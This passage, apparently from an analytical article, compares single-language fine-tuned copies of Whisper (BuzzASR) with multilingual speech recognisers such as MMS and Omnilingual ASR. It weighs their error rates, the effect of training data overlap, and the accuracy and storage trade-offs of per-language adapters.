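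English, by contrast, gained nothing from having the model to itself, even though it has by far the most data and so should need the most capacity and gain the most. Radford and colleagues' comparison had already suggested this, because sharing had stopped hurting English performance at well below this model size.

For languages with little data, the new recordings could account for much of the gain. Suppose Whisper had originally trained on 10 hours of a language and fine-tuning added another 100. By the fourth-root rule, 11 times as much speech should cut the error rate by a factor of $11^{1/4} \approx 1.8$. The median language in BuzzASR improved by a factor of 2.2. The comparison is rough because the rule describes differences in word error rate between languages in an earlier Whisper, while the BuzzASR figure is for character error rate.

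The new models also had the advantage of being trained on the same two collections used for the test. To estimate this advantage, the team trained models for 17 languages on FLEURS alone and tested them on Common Voice. Models trained on both collections did better on Common Voice by a factor of 1.15. Singh and colleagues reasonably conclude that familiarity with the collections explains some of the gains, but can't explain an average improvement by a factor of 2.8. Still, both collections consist of people reading sentences aloud, so the results don't show how well the models would do on phone calls or meetings.

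A direct test of the capacity explanation would fine-tune one copy of Whisper on all 102 languages, using the same recordings, and compare it with the separate copies. Singh and colleagues came closest to this by fine-tuning on pairs of languages. In nearly every case, a language did better alone. The median error rate was about 25% higher in the paired models, although they call the harm slight. The increase was about the same for related languages, like Catalan and Galician, as for unrelated ones, like German and Swahili. The exception was the pairing of Cantonese and Georgian, which improved Cantonese by a factor of 1.38 and hardly changed Georgian.

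A model that already covers 99 languages probably has the capacity for two, so conflicting updates are a more likely cause. The single-language models may also have benefited, as in the Qwen3-ASR experiment, from having training stopped at the best point for each.

### Broader models with small adapters

Models that cover many more languages than Whisper often match or beat the single-language copies. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a family of Meta recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before. BuzzASR had a lower character error rate than the 1-billion-parameter version in 60 of its 102 languages, but beat the 7-billion-parameter version in only 42. It beat MMS, an earlier Meta recogniser with a billion parameters and more than 1,100 languages, in 53.

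| Language | Whisper, 1.55B | Best BuzzASR, 1.55B | MMS, 1B | Omnilingual, 1B | Omnilingual, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3% | 4.4% | 6.6% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Welsh | 12.9% | 5.2% | 9.6% | 11.7% | 7.4% |
| Irish | 77.1% | 15.7% | 25.1% | 26.7% | 20.8% |
| Amharic | 191.4% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 12.7% | 7.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Zulu | 41.3% | 11.9% | 6.4% | 6.9% | 5.6% |

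In Swahili and Zulu, even the billion-parameter models made far fewer errors than the dedicated copies, although they cover more than ten times as many languages as Whisper. The models differ in design and training data, so their scores can't isolate the effect of sharing parameters among languages. But they do show that covering over a thousand languages doesn't necessarily make a model of this size bad at a given language.

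MMS also provides a more controlled test. For *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained model on 61 languages and on larger sets up to 1,107. In a second version, they then froze the shared weights and gave each language its own adapters and its own output layer for choosing characters. These parts trained for only 2,000 further updates on the language's own speech. An adapter set has about 2 million parameters, or 0.2% of the model. (The paper gives 2%, apparently a slip.)

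Going from 61 languages to 1,107 raised the character error rate in the fully shared model by 5.1 points on FLEURS, as mentioned earlier, and by 2.1 points on Common Voice. With adapters and separate output layers, the increases were 0.4 and 0.2. Word error rates on 54 FLEURS languages, measured with the help of an additional language model, show no harm at all in the version with adapters:

| | 61 languages | 1,107 languages |
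|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| Separate adapters and output layers | 19.1% | 18.7% |

Two million parameters per language are probably too few to make up for a serious shortage of capacity, but they could well reduce the confusion between languages, which the paper gives as the main cause. Choosing an adapter specifies the language, and a separate output layer keeps the model from writing characters that the language does not use. In the 51-language experiment by Pratap and colleagues, a simple language label removed the loss for high-resource languages. The MMS team did not test a label alone, so the adapters may also have helped in other ways.

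Pfeiffer and colleagues concluded from their work on text that adapters cannot remove the curse of multilinguality once training is over, but in MMS adapters largely did. The two results are compatible if the shared weights in MMS still represented each sound well and the model mostly failed at identifying the spoken language.

A later MMS model for 1,162 languages, trained on several collections, was nearly as accurate as models fine-tuned for far fewer languages. On audiobook recordings in eight languages, it had a word error rate of 9.0%, against 8.7% for a model fine-tuned on that collection alone. On European Parliament speeches in 14 languages, the corresponding rates were 10.6% and 10.3%.

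Adapters also need far less storage. The 102 BuzzASR models contain about 158 billion parameters, or about 316 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. MMS with adapters for the same number of languages would have about 1.2 billion parameters, not counting the output layers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a multilingual model may cope better with speakers who switch between languages.

It is unclear whether full copies, which take more storage than adapters, are also more accurate. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which lighter methods lost some accuracy, but they did not test any themselves. In Palmeira Ferraz's experiment, with 14 hours of speech per language, both LoRA and language modules did better than fine-tuning all the weights. BuzzASR had at most 14 hours of speech for each of the 25 languages found only in FLEURS, so adapters might have worked at least as well for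 those languages.
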